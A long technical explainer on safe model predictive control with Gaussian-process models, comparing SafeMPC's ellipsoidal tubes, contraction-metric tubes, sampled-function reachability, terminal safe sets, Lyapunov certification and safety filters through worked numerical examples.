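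Simpler shapes such as boxes and balls can do worse. In *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025) note that methods using these shapes often predict exponentially growing sets even for stable linear systems. For example, repeatedly applying the matrix with rows (0.9, 0.5) and (0, 0.9) shrinks every state toward zero, but a single application can lengthen a vector by up to 18%. A method that uses only this figure must enlarge its ball by 18% at every step. The product AQAᵀ avoids this, at least for the linear part of the calculation, because it applies the matrix itself to the set.

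### Why one probability covers every step

If the GP bound holds at every state and input, the rest of the calculation is deterministic. A state inside one ellipsoid must lead to a state inside the next, because each approximation only enlarges the set. The plan starts from a known state, so by induction the whole trajectory stays in the tube.

The tube therefore holds with the same probability as the GP bound, at least 1 − δ, for a plan of any length. It also holds for every plan the optimiser evaluates and rejects. SafeMPC does not need to assume that the steps are independent, because whenever the GP bound is valid, the tube holds at every step.

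The GP bound and the limits on slope and curvature apply only within the permitted states X and inputs U. Koller and colleagues point out that once any ellipsoid extends beyond X, the tube is no longer guaranteed to contain the trajectory. The planner rejects such plans anyway, since they would violate the constraints.

### How fast the tube grows

A system with one state variable shows what decides the width of a tube. Let its next state be 1.2·x + u + g(x), where the error g depends only on the state and has a slope of at most 0.3. Suppose also that β·σ is 0.1 everywhere. The ellipsoid is now an interval, and its half-width w changes according to

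wₜ₊₁ = (1.2 + 0.3)·wₜ + 0.1

From a known starting state, the half-widths over the first four steps are 0.10, 0.25, 0.48 and 0.81. After ten steps the half-width is 11.3. Each step multiplies the uncertainty from earlier steps by 1.5 and adds the same amount of new uncertainty.

This calculation fixes the inputs in advance, but the controller will measure the state at every step and correct deviations. Koller and colleagues allow for this by planning a feedback rule, u = ū + K(x − x̄), instead of a fixed input. Here ū is the input when the state is at the ellipsoid's centre, x̄, and K determines how strongly the controller responds to a deviation. With K = −0.4, the term 1.2 becomes 0.8 and the growth factor becomes 1.1. The half-widths are then 0.10, 0.21, 0.33 and 0.46 over the first four steps, and 1.6 after ten.

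Stronger feedback would stop the growth. With K = −0.7, the factor is 0.8 and the half-width never exceeds 0.5. But feedback makes the input vary with the state, so the planner must keep ū far enough from the motor's limits to leave room for corrections. With K = −0.4, the fourth input can differ from ū by 0.13 in either direction. If g also depends on the input, the corrections add to the uncertainty, and the term L·r is multiplied by √(1 + K²), an increase of about 8% for K = −0.4.

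Feedback cannot remove the contribution of L either, so in this method the factor never falls below 0.3, however well K cancels the dynamics of h. If the limit on the slope of g were 1 or more, the tube would keep growing for every K.

In principle, the planner could choose K along with the inputs. Koller and colleagues found this numerically difficult and slow, so they fix K beforehand in all their experiments and optimise only ū. They also approximate the largest eigenvalue needed to compute r. Finding it requires an iterative method, which they stop after p² rounds (four for the pendulum). They report that this seems accurate enough. The usual estimate from such a method approaches the true value from below, so stopping early can make the tube slightly too narrow. A strict guarantee would need a small margin for this error.

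### Using the slope of the learned model

The 2018 calculation uses the GP's mean at the centre of the ellipsoid but ignores how the mean changes around it. Even if the controller has learned the slope of g accurately, the tube still allows for any slope between −L and L. The version that Koller and colleagues added in 2019 includes the slope of the GP's mean in the linear model. If A_μ contains the mean's slopes, the matrix A becomes A + A_μ, and the error bound becomes

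dⱼ = β·(σⱼ(x̄, u) + L_σ·r) + ½·(Cⱼ + C_μ)·r²

where L_σ limits the slope of the standard deviation and C_μ the curvature of the mean.

Suppose that in the example without feedback the GP has learned a slope of −0.3, that β·L_σ is 0.1 and that C_μ is 0.2. The growth factor is then about 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0, and the fourth half-width is 0.41, about half the earlier 0.81. If the learned slope is +0.3, the fourth half-width is 0.97, so the newer calculation gives a wider tube than the earlier one. Knowing the slope helps when the error pulls states together, but a correct tube has to widen when the error pushes them apart. Koller and colleagues therefore claim only that the 2019 version may be less conservative in many applications.

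Its more dependable advantage is that L_σ and C_μ describe functions the computer already has, so an optimisation method can search for them, whereas L describes the unknown function g and has to come from an assumption, such as the norm bound B. However, L_σ and C_μ change whenever the GP receives new data, and L_σ can be large. With a squared-exponential kernel of variance 1 and length-scale ℓ, σ rises from zero with slope 1/ℓ around a single noise-free reading. The norm bound limits the slope of g to B/ℓ. The usual formulas give a theoretical β of at least B, so near an isolated reading β·L_σ is at least as large as the slope limit it replaces. More readings nearby, or a smaller β such as the 2 used in the experiments, reduce β·L_σ.

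The two versions also differ in where they rely on the GP bound. The 2018 version requires it to hold only at the centres of the ellipsoids, which are known at planning time, whereas the 2019 version requires it at the states the system will visit, which depend on the unknown g. A bound that holds at every input covers both cases.

### Gaussian approximations

Many GP controllers describe the future state by a normal distribution instead of an ellipsoidal enclosure, and update its mean and covariance matrix at every step. In the simplest version, the new mean is the model's prediction from the old mean. The new covariance is the old one, mapped through the slopes of the model, plus the GP's variance. *Zero-Order Optimization for Gaussian Process-based Model Predictive Control* (2022) includes the means, inputs and covariances of the whole plan in one optimisation problem and solves it through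 a series of quadratic approximations.

The result is usually an approximation even if the GP describes the system correctly, because a nonlinear function of a normally distributed state is not normally distributed. Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* that the standard linearised method also treats the GP's errors at successive steps as independent, although they all come from the same unknown function.

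For example, if a motor's strength is uncertain, each input u might move the position by (1 + θ)·u, where θ is a fixed unknown number with a standard deviation of 0.05. After four pushes of size 1 in the same direction, the position differs from the prediction by 4θ, which has a standard deviation of 0.20. If the errors at the four steps were independent, the standard deviation would be only 0.10. A planner that assumed independence would calculate about a 95% chance that the position is within 0.20 of its prediction, when the actual chance is 68%.

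Koller and colleagues use Gaussian approximations too, but only to estimate how well a plan will perform. In 2018 they used an especially rough one that takes each step's spread from the GP's variance alone and ignores the spread from earlier steps. This does not affect the guarantee, because each new plan must still be certified as safe using a separate ellipsoidal tube.

### A tube with one variable for its size

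Dubied and colleagues keep the worst-case guarantee but do most of the geometric computation before the system runs. They compute a contraction metric, which is a measure of distance between states that can vary across the state space, and choose it so that any two trajectories approach each other at a rate of at least ρ under a suitable feedback controller. The tube consists of all states within a distance s of the planned trajectory in this metric, so the planner only has to predict the number s while the system runs.

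They treat time as continuous, and s follows the equation

ds/dt = −(ρ − L_G)·s + G·β·σ(x̄) + E

The constant L_G accounts for the slope of the unknown function, G converts the model's error into the new distance, and E covers outside disturbances such as wind. If ρ is greater than L_G, the tube stays bounded. With ρ − L_G = 0.5 per second and a total of 0.1 per second from model error and disturbances, s approaches 0.2 and never exceeds it. A SafeMPC tube for a system with six state variables has to carry a symmetric 6-by-6 matrix with 21 distinct entries through the plan.

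The method also avoids the curvature remainder that SafeMPC adds at every step. This remainder can make a tube diverge even when the feedback is strong. In the scalar example with a growth factor of 0.8, the half-width levels off at 0.5 without curvature. With a curvature term of ½·C·w², it levels off only if C is at most 0.2. If C is larger, the remainder and the interval keep increasing each other, and the half-width grows without limit.

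Dubied and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables and two inputs. The unknown function was the extra lift near the ground, and the quadrotor had to fly over a hill. SafeMPC's ellipsoids grew exponentially and diverged numerically after about one second, or seven time steps. Their tube remained bounded over a 50-step plan lasting 7.5 seconds. The point at which SafeMPC's tube fails must depend on the constants and feedback used, but the comparison shows how much a fixed metric can help on a difficult system.

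The method needs more prior knowledge than a norm bound on g. It requires a known set that contains all possible slopes of g, and the contraction condition must hold for every one of them. Finding a metric means solving a system of matrix inequalities, and the method does not apply if the system has no solution. For the quadrotor, the offline computation took five and a half minutes. The limits on the slope came from the true function, which is known in simulation but not for a real quadrotor. Dubied and colleagues also assumed a β of 3 instead of calculating it, so this experiment has the same gap between theorem and practice as SafeMPC's experiments with β = 2.

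A second version of the controller updates the model during the flight. A new GP's intervals may extend beyond the old ones, so an update could widen the tube at some states. To prevent this, Dubied and colleagues keep several GPs and intersect their intervals. In the simulated flight over the hill, this version reached the target region 6% sooner than the one without learning, with a 9% lower tracking cost.

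Both versions are still slow. One iteration of the optimiser takes 51 milliseconds without learning and 89 with it, mostly because of the GP evaluations. The time step is 150 milliseconds, enough for at most two iterations without learning or one with it, but the experiment allowed up to 50.

### Sampling whole functions

Ellipsoidal and scalar tubes both let the model's error take its worst value independently at every step. The real error can't, because g stays the same throughout a plan. Suppose the uncertain motor's θ lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and the plan is to push once right and once left. Whatever θ is, the two movements cancel and the system returns exactly to its starting point. A step-by-step calculation allows for a strong motor on the way out and a weak one on the way back, or the reverse, so it ends with an uncertainty of 0.2 in either direction.

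One remedy is to train a GP to predict several steps ahead directly. Prajapat and colleagues note that this makes the learning problem more nonlinear and adds inputs. A five-step prediction for the pendulum depends on two state variables and five torques, so the GP has seven inputs instead of three.

Their own approach starts from the set of all functions that lie within the GP's confidence bounds everywhere. They look for one sequence of inputs that satisfies the constraints for every function in this set, with each predicted trajectory following a single function from beginning to end. If such a sequence exists and its trajectories all end in a suitable safe set, the real system satisfies the constraints with the probability that the GP bound holds. Their bound uses the formula with 4λ, so it needs the same correction as SafeMPC's.

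The set contains infinitely many functions, so the exact problem is intractable. Prajapat and colleagues instead draw a finite number of functions from the GP and plan for all of them together. A computer cannot store a whole random function, so the method draws values only where the planner needs them. It draws a value at one input, adds that value to the GP's data as if it had been measured, and then draws the next value from the updated GP. This keeps each function consistent along its trajectory and from one round of optimisation to the next. The method discards functions that leave the confidence bounds at any sampled input.

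The calculations for different functions can run in parallel on a graphics processor. In simulations of a pendulum and a car, Prajapat and colleagues report more accurate sets than those from SafeMPC's ellipsoids or the linearised Gaussian method, with computing times short enough for real-time control. But the finite version has no guarantee of its own, because the system can leave the region that the samples cover if the real motor is weaker than every sampled one.

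Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, supply the missing guarantee by calculating how many functions are enough. They want at least one sampled function to lie within a tolerance ε of the true g at every input, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This holds if the number of samples N satisfies

N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − e^−(C + φ(ε)))

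Here C bounds half the squared RKHS norm of the difference between the true function g and the GP's mean, and φ(ε) is larger when a random function from the GP is less likely to stay within ε of zero everywhere. Unlike sampling methods that assume the samples and the truth have the same distribution, this result does not require g to be a random draw from the GP.

Nobody knows which of the samples is the close one, so the method puts a narrow tube around each. Each tube needs to cover only the tolerance ε and any disturbances, because the samples account for the rest of the uncertainty. With a growth factor of 1.5, ε = 0.01 and no disturbances, the tube's half-widths are 0.010, 0.025, 0.048 and 0.081, a tenth of those in the earlier example.

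C and φ appear in an exponent, so the required number of samples grows rapidly with their sum. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives 26 samples if C + φ is 2, about 81,000 if it is 10 and 1.8 billion if it is 20. Before any data arrive, C equals B²/2. The norm bound of 20 that Jagdt and colleagues used for their simulated pendulum would make C 200 and require more than 10⁸⁷ samples. Data can lower C, but a smaller tolerance ε raises φ. For the squared-exponential kernel and the pendulum's three inputs, the known upper limit on φ grows with the fourth power of ln(1/ε), so reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies that limit by 16. Prajapat and colleagues report accurate enclosures for a simulated car and safe control of a simulated pendulum. Still, the theorem is most useful where the GP already approximates the function well or the norm bound is small.

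### Random disturbances

SafeMPC's tube assumes a deterministic system. It covers only uncertainty about g, so it doesn't account for random disturbances such as a gust of wind. Koller and colleagues say they made this assumption because it is difficult to find a backup controller and a safe set for a system with random transitions. The 2024 sampling method makes the same assumption.

If the disturbance has a known limit, the tube calculation needs only one more term. In the scalar example with feedback, a disturbance of at most 0.05 per step increases the half-widths from 0.10, 0.21, 0.33 and 0.46 to 0.15, 0.32, 0.50 and 0.70. The constant E in Dubied and colleagues' equation has the same role, and their quadrotor simulation includes a bounded wind disturbance. The finite-sample method also adds the disturbance to the tube around each sampled function.

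Learning cannot remove the part of the width caused by disturbances. If more data reduce β·σ from 0.1 to 0.01, the fourth half-width falls to 0.05 without disturbances but only to 0.28 with them. Disturbances also limit what a controller can learn safely. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) require plans to be safe for every function within the GP bounds and every disturbance up to a fixed size. They prove that their controller learns the dynamics in finite time to any chosen tolerance above a level proportional to the size of the disturbance.

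An error in measuring the current state has a similar effect, but enters only at the start of each plan. If the measurement of the initial state is accurate to within 0.05, the fourth half-width in the example without feedback rises from 0.81 to 1.07.

These extensions assume a known limit on the disturbance instead of no disturbance, and that assumption may be just as hard to justify. Suppose gusts follow a normal distribution and an engineer sets the limit at three standard deviations. Each gust has a 0.27% chance of exceeding it, but over 1,000 independent steps the chance that at least one does is 93%. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a limit of about 4.4 standard deviations, and the tube then has to allow for a gust of that size at every step of every plan.

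## The way back to a safe set and the proof of safety

A tube that stays within the constraints for four steps does not guarantee safety after that. Consider a system with one state variable, whose next state is 1.2·x + u + g(x). The state must stay between −10 and 10 and the input between −1 and 1, and the GP bounds g between −0.1 and 0.1. Starting from x = 1, a plan that applies u = 1 for four steps ends at about 7.4, give or take 0.54, so its whole tube stays within the constraints. But no input can then keep the state below 10, because above 5.5 the state grows at every step even with u = −1 and g = −0.1. With u = −1 and g = 0, it passes 10 on the fourth step after the plan ends.

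A longer plan can also end in a state that has no safe continuation, so SafeMPC requires the last set of the tube to lie inside the safe set. This condition is called a terminal constraint. In the example, the interval from −1 to 1 is a safe set for the backup controller u = −0.7·x, because from any state in the interval the next state, 0.5·x + g(x), lies within 0.6 of zero. A plan that ends in this interval can therefore be continued safely for any number of steps, although the planner has computed only a few.

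The terminal constraint makes the plan's length a compromise. With inputs fixed in advance, a one-step plan can guarantee a return to the safe set from x = 1.58 at most, a four-step plan from 2.81, and a six-step plan from 3.33. But the tube also widens, and after seven steps its half-width is 1.29 while the safe set's is 1, so no seven-step plan can satisfy the terminal constraint, even from x = 0. Feedback or more data would allow longer plans.

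### The optimisation problem and the fallback

At each time step t, SafeMPC looks for a sequence of T inputs that solves the following problem:

minimise J(R₀, …, R_T)

subject to

R₀ = {xₜ}

Rᵢ₊₁ = m(Rᵢ, uᵢ) for i = 0, …, T − 1

Rᵢ ⊂ X for i = 1, …, T − 1

uᵢ(Rᵢ) ⊂ U for i = 0, …, T − 1

R_T ⊂ X_safe

The sets Rᵢ form the tube, and m is the one-step calculation that produces each ellipsoid from the one before. The set uᵢ(Rᵢ) contains every input that the planned feedback rule could produce. Any sequence that satisfies these conditions gives a return trajectory.

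The objective J can be anything, such as the distance to a goal or the expected information gain, because the safety argument uses only the constraints. For the same reason, the plan need not be optimal. The problem is non-convex, so a solver may stop at a mediocre plan, which reduces performance but not safety.

The solver may also fail to find a plan. In many robust MPC methods, engineers can prove that a solution at one step implies a solution at the next, a property called recursive feasibility. Koller and colleagues cannot prove it for SafeMPC without further assumptions. After the controller applies the first input, the rest of the old plan is one step too short, and there may be no extra step whose enlarged ellipsoid still fits inside the safe set. New readings also change the GP's intervals, so the new tube may violate constraints that the old one met.

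SafeMPC therefore keeps the last plan that passed. If the next problem has no solution, the controller drops the input it has just used from that plan, adds the backup controller at the end and follows the result. Suppose the plan returns the state from x = 2.8 to the safe set in four steps, applying u = −1 at each. If the solver fails at the next step, the stored plan becomes three inputs of −1 followed by the backup controller. After three more failures, only the backup controller is left. By then the state lies between about −0.1 and 0.98, inside the safe set. Whenever the solver finds a new plan, that plan replaces what remains of the old one.

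At the start, the stored plan uses only the backup controller, so the system can act safely before it has learned anything. A slow solver does not compromise safety as long as the controller treats a missed deadline as a failure and continues the stored plan.

The old plan remains valid after the model changes because its certificate depends on whether the GP bound was correct when the controller adopted the plan. Later readings cannot alter that, but they can reveal a mistake. If the intervals before and after an update do not overlap at some input, at least one of them is wrong. SafeMPC does not check for this, but an engineer could easily add such a check.

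### The theorem and its premises

The safety theorem of Koller and colleagues states that the system is δ-safe under this algorithm. Its premises, some of which the papers place in the problem statement or in the tube calculation, are these:

1. The system is deterministic, and the controller knows the present state exactly. If gusts of wind push the system, it can leave the tube of a certified plan. On the return from 2.8, a push of 0.05 at every step would add 0.27 to the final state, so it could end at 1.24, outside the safe set.

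2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the GP bounds hold wherever the planner relies on them, after every update. If they fail, the controller may accept a way back that does not exist.

3. The limits on slope and curvature are correct, and the computed tube encloses every state they allow. An error here affects only plans of two or more steps, because the first step starts from a single known state. The tube is then too narrow just where the controller ventures furthest from the safe set.

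4. From any state in the safe set, the backup controller keeps the state in X and the input in U for ever. If it doesn't, the system can fail after completing a perfectly good return trajectory. More data do not correct the mistake, since the algorithm updates the GP but never the safe set.

5. The system starts in the safe set. From anywhere else, the controller has nothing to fall back on if the first optimisation fails. If the first optimisation succeeds, though, the rest of the argument works from any starting state.

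The proof assumes that the GP bounds hold and uses induction over time steps. It shows that at every step, following the stored plan and then the backup controller forever respects all the constraints. This is true at the start, when the state is in the safe set and the plan consists only of the backup controller. If the solver finds a new plan at a later step, the plan's tube stays within the constraints and ends in the safe set, where the backup controller takes over. If the solver finds no new plan, the controller follows the rest of the previous one, which was already safe to the end. The input applied at each step is therefore safe.

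As with a single tube, the only probabilistic part is the assumption that the bounds hold, so the induction adds no risk at each step. The theorem does not guarantee progress. If every tube is too wide for the safe set, the controller runs the backup controller forever. It then stays safe but learns nothing about the states outside that set.

### What the 2019 paper relaxed

The 2018 version required the safe set to be invariant, meaning that the backup controller had to keep the system inside the set once it entered. The 2019 version allows the system to leave the safe set as long as the backup controller keeps it within the constraint set X.

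This allows simple safe sets. SafeMPC needs a set with flat sides so that it can check the last ellipsoid against each side. For a pendulum, the obvious choice is a box, such as angles up to 0.1 radians and angular velocities up to 0.5 radians per second. With short time steps this box is not invariant, because a pendulum leaning 0.1 radians and moving outward goes past 0.1 before any torque can reverse its motion. The box can still meet the weaker requirement if the backup controller stops the pendulum a little further out.

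The 2019 assumption has a small gap because it covers only the states, while the 2018 version also required the backup controller to respect the input limits inside the safe set. δ-safety also covers inputs, so the theorem needs the backup controller to respect these limits everywhere it may take the system, including outside the safe set.

### How the experiments obtained a safe set

For the pendulum, Koller and colleagues used a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) as the backup controller. An LQR is a linear feedback rule that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs, and here the weights were 1 for the angle, 2 for the angular velocity and 20 for the torque. They computed the rule from the approximate prior model according to the 2018 paper, but from the true system, linearised around the upright position, according to the 2019 paper.

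The difference has a limited effect because a controller for a small neighbourhood can tolerate a fairly poor model. For a frictionless pendulum, an LQR that penalises torque heavily responds to small tilts with about twice the torque needed to cancel gravity. If the design assumed a mass 20% too low, the controller would still apply about 1.6 times the torque needed to cancel gravity, which is enough to balance the real pendulum.

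Finding the states from which this controller can recover is much harder. In both papers the safe set is a conservative polygon inside the true region of attraction, the set of states from which the backup controller brings the pendulum back upright. Finding that region requires the true dynamics, which the learning algorithm is not supposed to have. They are available in a simulation, but an engineer with a real machine has to get the safe set another way.

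The papers say that the torque limit makes the pendulum fall beyond a certain angle. But with the printed mass of 0.15 kg and length of 0.5 m, gravity exerts a torque of at most 0.74 newton-metres, and the stated input limit is 1. Taken literally, these values would let the motor hold the pendulum still at any angle. The input is probably rescaled in the experiments, in which case the safe set depends on a scaling factor that the papers do not give.

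The cart-pole also had an LQR controller computed from the linearised true system, with weights of 4, 8, 12 and 2 on the state variables and 40 on the input. Koller and colleagues do not explain how they chose the cart-pole's safe set. The experiments therefore test SafeMPC with a good safe set and backup controller already supplied, and leave open whether anyone could find them for an unknown machine. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that finding them is difficult for general systems.

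### Certifying a larger region with a Lyapunov function

One way to get a safe set without knowing the true dynamics is to start from a very small one and enlarge it with data. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) does this with a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If v falls at every step from every state with v(x) ≤ c, a system that starts in this set of states never leaves it and eventually converges to the target.

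With a learned model, the next value of v is uncertain. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore require the highest plausible value to be lower than the present one. They check this at the points of a grid, with a margin for the states in between:

v(h + μ) + L_v·β·σ < v(x) − M·τ

where h + μ is the predicted next state, L_v limits the slope of v, and τ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. The constant M is L_v·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_v, where L_f and L_π limit the slopes of the system and the controller. If the condition holds at every grid point with v(x) ≤ c, the whole set is a region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ.

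In the one-variable example, let v be |x| and let the controller be u = −0.7·x, cut off at −1 and 1. Suppose the slope of g is at most 0.3. Then M is 3.55, and with τ = 0.01 the margin is about 0.04. The test succeeds when |x| is between 0.28 and 4.32, so the method could expand the safe set from 1 to 4.3. No controller can guarantee a return from beyond 4.5, because g might be 0.1 everywhere.

The test fails near zero, where the uncertainty of 0.1 is larger than the expected decrease in v. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid this by assuming an initial controller that is already stable in a small region, and they take the decrease in v there as given. They suggest designing this controller with the prior model, since most models are accurate close to the target. This makes the assumption about the backup controller much weaker but does not remove it.

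The theory also assumes that a Lyapunov function is given. For mechanical systems, the energy is a good candidate. Another is the total future cost from a state, as used in reinforcement learning, which falls at every step if every state other than the target has a positive cost. Finding the controller with the largest certified region is intractable in general, so the practical algorithm approximates it.

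To use the result in SafeMPC, an engineer would have to fit a flat-sided set inside the certified region. One δ covers both the certificate and the tubes if they rely on the same GP bounds, but the two risks add up if the certificate comes from a separate model with its own δ.

### Ending a plan without a terminal constraint

*Online learning-based Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Models and Stability Guarantees* (Maiworm, Limon and Findeisen, 2019) leaves the terminal constraint out of the optimisation. The planner predicts with the GP's mean, without a tube, and adds a terminal cost that grows with the distance between the end of the plan and the target. A factor λ of at least 1 multiplies this cost, and a larger λ enlarges the set of starting states for which the stability proof holds.

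The proof still relies on a safe region. Maiworm and colleagues assume that, throughout a region around the target, some controller makes the terminal cost fall while respecting the constraints. They propose deriving this controller from the GP by linearising the learned model at the target and computing an LQR. This needs good data near the target but no knowledge of the true system. The predictive controller adds new data to the model only if they do not raise the optimal predicted cost, since an update could otherwise undo the decrease in cost that the proof relies on.

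Maiworm and colleagues obtain input-to-state stability, meaning that the distance to the target is at most the sum of a term that decays over time and a term that depends on the largest prediction error. Guaranteeing the constraints also requires a fixed limit on the prediction error. The optimisation is simpler than SafeMPC's, but they point out that the method may work from fewer starting states. It also suits a different purpose, because the controller plans with the mean of its model and so does not become more cautious where the model is uncertain.

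### Growing a safe set from earlier plans

*Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) enlarges the safe set with the states on successful plans the controller has already computed. Each of these states has a known way back, so later plans may end there.

For a linear model with convex constraints, the same is true of every state in between. Suppose one plan leads back from state a and another from state b. The average of the two input sequences, applied from the point halfway between a and b, produces the average of the two paths, which also respects the constraints. The new safe set can therefore include all weighted averages of states on earlier plans. This argument fails without convexity. For example, if one plan passes an obstacle on the left and the other passes it on the right, their average runs into it.

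The safe set can start as a single point, such as the state of rest. An engineer who later changes the linear model would have to rebuild the set, because the old plans are trajectories of the old model.

Their planner works with a nominal state z, which follows the linear model exactly, and a feedback rule keeps the real state x close to it. The difference e = x − z follows

eₜ₊₁ = (A + BK)·eₜ + w_θ + w_s

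where A and B define the linear model, K is the feedback, w_θ is the model's error and w_s is random noise. From this, Wabersich and colleagues compute a set that contains e at each step with a chosen probability, and tighten the constraints on z by the size of that set.

SafeMPC starts each new plan from the measured state, whereas this method starts from the next nominal state. The rest of the previous plan, extended by the backup controller, is therefore always a valid new plan, even if the noise is unbounded. This gives the method the recursive feasibility that SafeMPC lacks.

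In return, the method guarantees only a chance constraint for each step, which is weaker than δ-safety. A stronger guarantee would be hard to give with unbounded noise, since a large enough disturbance will eventually occur. The method also requires a set that contains the model's error at every state and input. For an uncertain linear system, that error grows without limit far from the origin, so Wabersich and colleagues assume that it stays bounded outside a large region.

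### Planning for safety and performance together

A return trajectory is a poor guide to performance. It allows for the worst case at every step, and it has to be short because the tube widens. Koller and colleagues compare it to emergency braking in a racing car. A plan to slow the car down can be short, but a planner has to look much further ahead to judge how steering before a bend affects the speed after it.

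The controller plans a performance trajectory alongside the return trajectory. It has its own horizon of H steps and its own model, usually a Gaussian approximation with no guarantee. In the cart-pole study H is 15, while the return trajectories have at most four steps. The solver optimises both trajectories at once, and they are linked only by sharing their first r inputs, where r is at least 1. The safety proof still holds because the controller applies the first input of a certified return trajectory.

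The 2019 paper argues against a simpler two-stage design, in which the controller first finds the best inputs while ignoring safety and then applies the safe inputs closest to them. In the paper's example, the state x is an integer and the next state is x + u, where u is −1, 0 or 1. The constraints allow only states of zero or more, and all of these are safe. State −1 has the lowest cost, −2, while state 1 has a cost of −1 and all other states have a cost of 0.

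The system starts at 0. The best input without regard to safety is −1, which leads to the forbidden state. The nearest safe input is 0, which leaves the system where it is. The same happens at every later step, so the system stays at 0 forever, although an input of 1 would take it straight to the best permitted state.

Planning both trajectories together is meant to prevent this. The first input now has to be safe, which leaves 0 and 1 as possible next states, and a planner that counts only the next state's cost chooses 1. But a planner that looks further ahead can get stuck again if the trajectories share only their first input, because the rest of the performance trajectory can still enter the forbidden state. Over the next three states, moving to 1 and staying there has a total cost of −3, while waiting at 0 for one step and then spending two steps at −1 has a total cost of −4. The planner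 therefore waits, and because the choice is the same at the next step, it waits again. Discounting later costs by 10% per step does not change the result.

The remedy is to keep the performance trajectory closer to what is permitted. If the safety and performance trajectories share all their inputs, the plan no longer includes state −1 and the system moves to 1. Constraints on the performance trajectory would have the same effect, even if the planner enforced them only approximately. In their pendulum experiment, Koller and colleagues penalise the distance between the two trajectories, which tends to have this effect too. The example therefore shows a problem with any planner that includes rewards in its objective that it will never be allowed to collect, and planning the two trajectories jointly does not rule this out.

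### The case for safety filters

A safety filter keeps the two-stage design. Another controller proposes an input, and the filter looks for a return trajectory whose first input is as close as possible to the proposal. If the proposal begins a return trajectory, the filter passes it on unchanged. SafeMPC becomes a safety filter if its objective J is the distance to the proposed input, and the proof of δ-safety still applies.

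Wabersich and colleagues value filters because they work with any controller. The controller may be a neural network, a method whose rewards can only be measured, or a human driver, whom the filter would assist much as electronic stability control does. MPC needs a formula for the objective, so it cannot perform all of these tasks itself. An engineer can also replace the learning method without proving safety again.

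Koller and colleagues object that a learner and a filter may perform badly together if neither accounts for the other, with the learner repeatedly pushing towards a constraint and the filter pulling it back. The integer example shows the worst case, but it assumes a planner that never accounts for the filter. A reinforcement learner that trains with the filter in place learns from the outcomes of the filtered actions. In the example, proposals of −1 and 0 both leave the system at 0 with no reward, while a proposal of 1 earns a reward, so the learner will prefer 1 once it has tried all three.

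Learning can still be slow. If the proposals were continuous, every value from −1 to 0 would have the same result, so a learner that adjusts its proposals in small steps could not tell which way to move them. Wabersich and colleagues describe an earlier remedy, which adds a penalty for the squared difference between the proposed and the applied input. This penalty falls as the proposal moves from −1 towards 0. They also show that in their convex problem the applied input varies continuously with the proposal, and that one can compute its derivative. The learner can use this derivative to account for the filter when it updates its policy.

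One test of the filter used a simulated car with six state variables and two inputs, which had to follow a winding path without moving more than a metre from the centre of the road. The learner adjusted a linear controller from one episode to the next. The filter planned 30 steps of a tenth of a second each, using a model built from 30 seconds of driving data. Allowing for errors reduced the one-metre limit to 0.87 metres. The car left the road in many of the first 30 episodes without the filter and in none with it. Over 100 repetitions, the learner converged slightly more slowly with the filter and ended with a slightly higher average cost.

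The safe set in this simulation consisted of states in which the car is in the middle of the road, pointing straight ahead, with no steering and no acceleration. From there, doing nothing is a valid backup controller, provided the road stays straight and empty. The tube had a probability of 98% per step, which would permit about one violation in an episode of 60 steps, so the filter had fewer violations than its guarantee allowed. That guarantee did not strictly apply, because the car's dynamics are nonlinear and the method for computing the model's error assumes a linear system.

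A filter of this kind needs a backup plan for when the proposed input fails the test. In their 2025 work on bandit exploration, Capone and colleagues removed the backup controller. When no input passes their filter, the controller collects more data until one does. This removes an assumption about one region of the state space but makes the method rely more heavily on the learned model.

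## Choosing what to learn without leaving safety

SafeMPC's safety theorem holds even if the backup controller runs forever and the system learns nothing new. Guaranteeing that the system also learns everything it safely could requires a separate objective and proof. Koller and colleagues gave an objective in 2018 but did not prove this guarantee.

### Seeking out uncertainty

For exploration, Koller and colleagues give SafeMPC an objective that rewards uncertainty. The planner looks for the state and input z = (x, u) with the largest value of

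σ₁(z) + … + σ_p(z)

among those that begin a return trajectory. Here σⱼ is the GP's standard deviation for state variable j. In the simplest version, an experimenter can put the pendulum into any state before each reading, so the planner searches over starting states as well.

The reason for choosing the most uncertain input lies in mutual information, which measures how much a set of readings reveals about g. For a single GP and readings at z₁ to zₙ it equals

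½ · [ln(1 + σ₀²(z₁)/λ²) + … + ln(1 + σₙ₋₁²(zₙ)/λ²)]

where σᵢ₋₁(zᵢ) is the standard deviation at zᵢ just before the reading there. Without the return condition, always reading at the most uncertain input provably collects close to the largest possible total, which is the information gain γ.

With several state variables, the sum of standard deviations only approximates this rule. Suppose the noise level λ is 0.1, one input has standard deviations of 1 and 0 for the pendulum's two variables, and another has 0.4 for both. The planner picks the first input because its sum is larger (1 against 0.8), although a measurement there gives less information (2.31 nats against 2.83). The sum also depends on the choice of units, since it adds radians to radians per second.

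Like the standard deviations, mutual information does not depend on the values of the readings, so a planner can compute it in advance. For the same reason, a planner cannot use it to detect that the kernel is wrong. It also does not discount readings from parts of the state space that no task will ever use.

Without resets, the pendulum has to travel to the states it needs to learn about. If the objective counts only the uncertainty at the current state, the planner can only choose which torque to apply there, and it isn't rewarded for heading towards unfamiliar states several steps away. Koller and colleagues therefore also tried a performance trajectory that sums the uncertainty over five steps. This gathered more information whenever the return trajectory had at least two steps.

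### How readings enlarge the region

In the earlier example with the next state 1.2·x + u + g(x), a GP bound of 0.1 on g allowed plans of at most six steps and a return from as far as x = 3.33. If readings reduce the bound to 0.05, plans can have up to eight steps and return from as far as x = 3.88. With a bound of 0.01, the limits are sixteen steps and x = 4.74. If g is exactly zero, no controller can return from x = 5 or beyond, even with an exact model.

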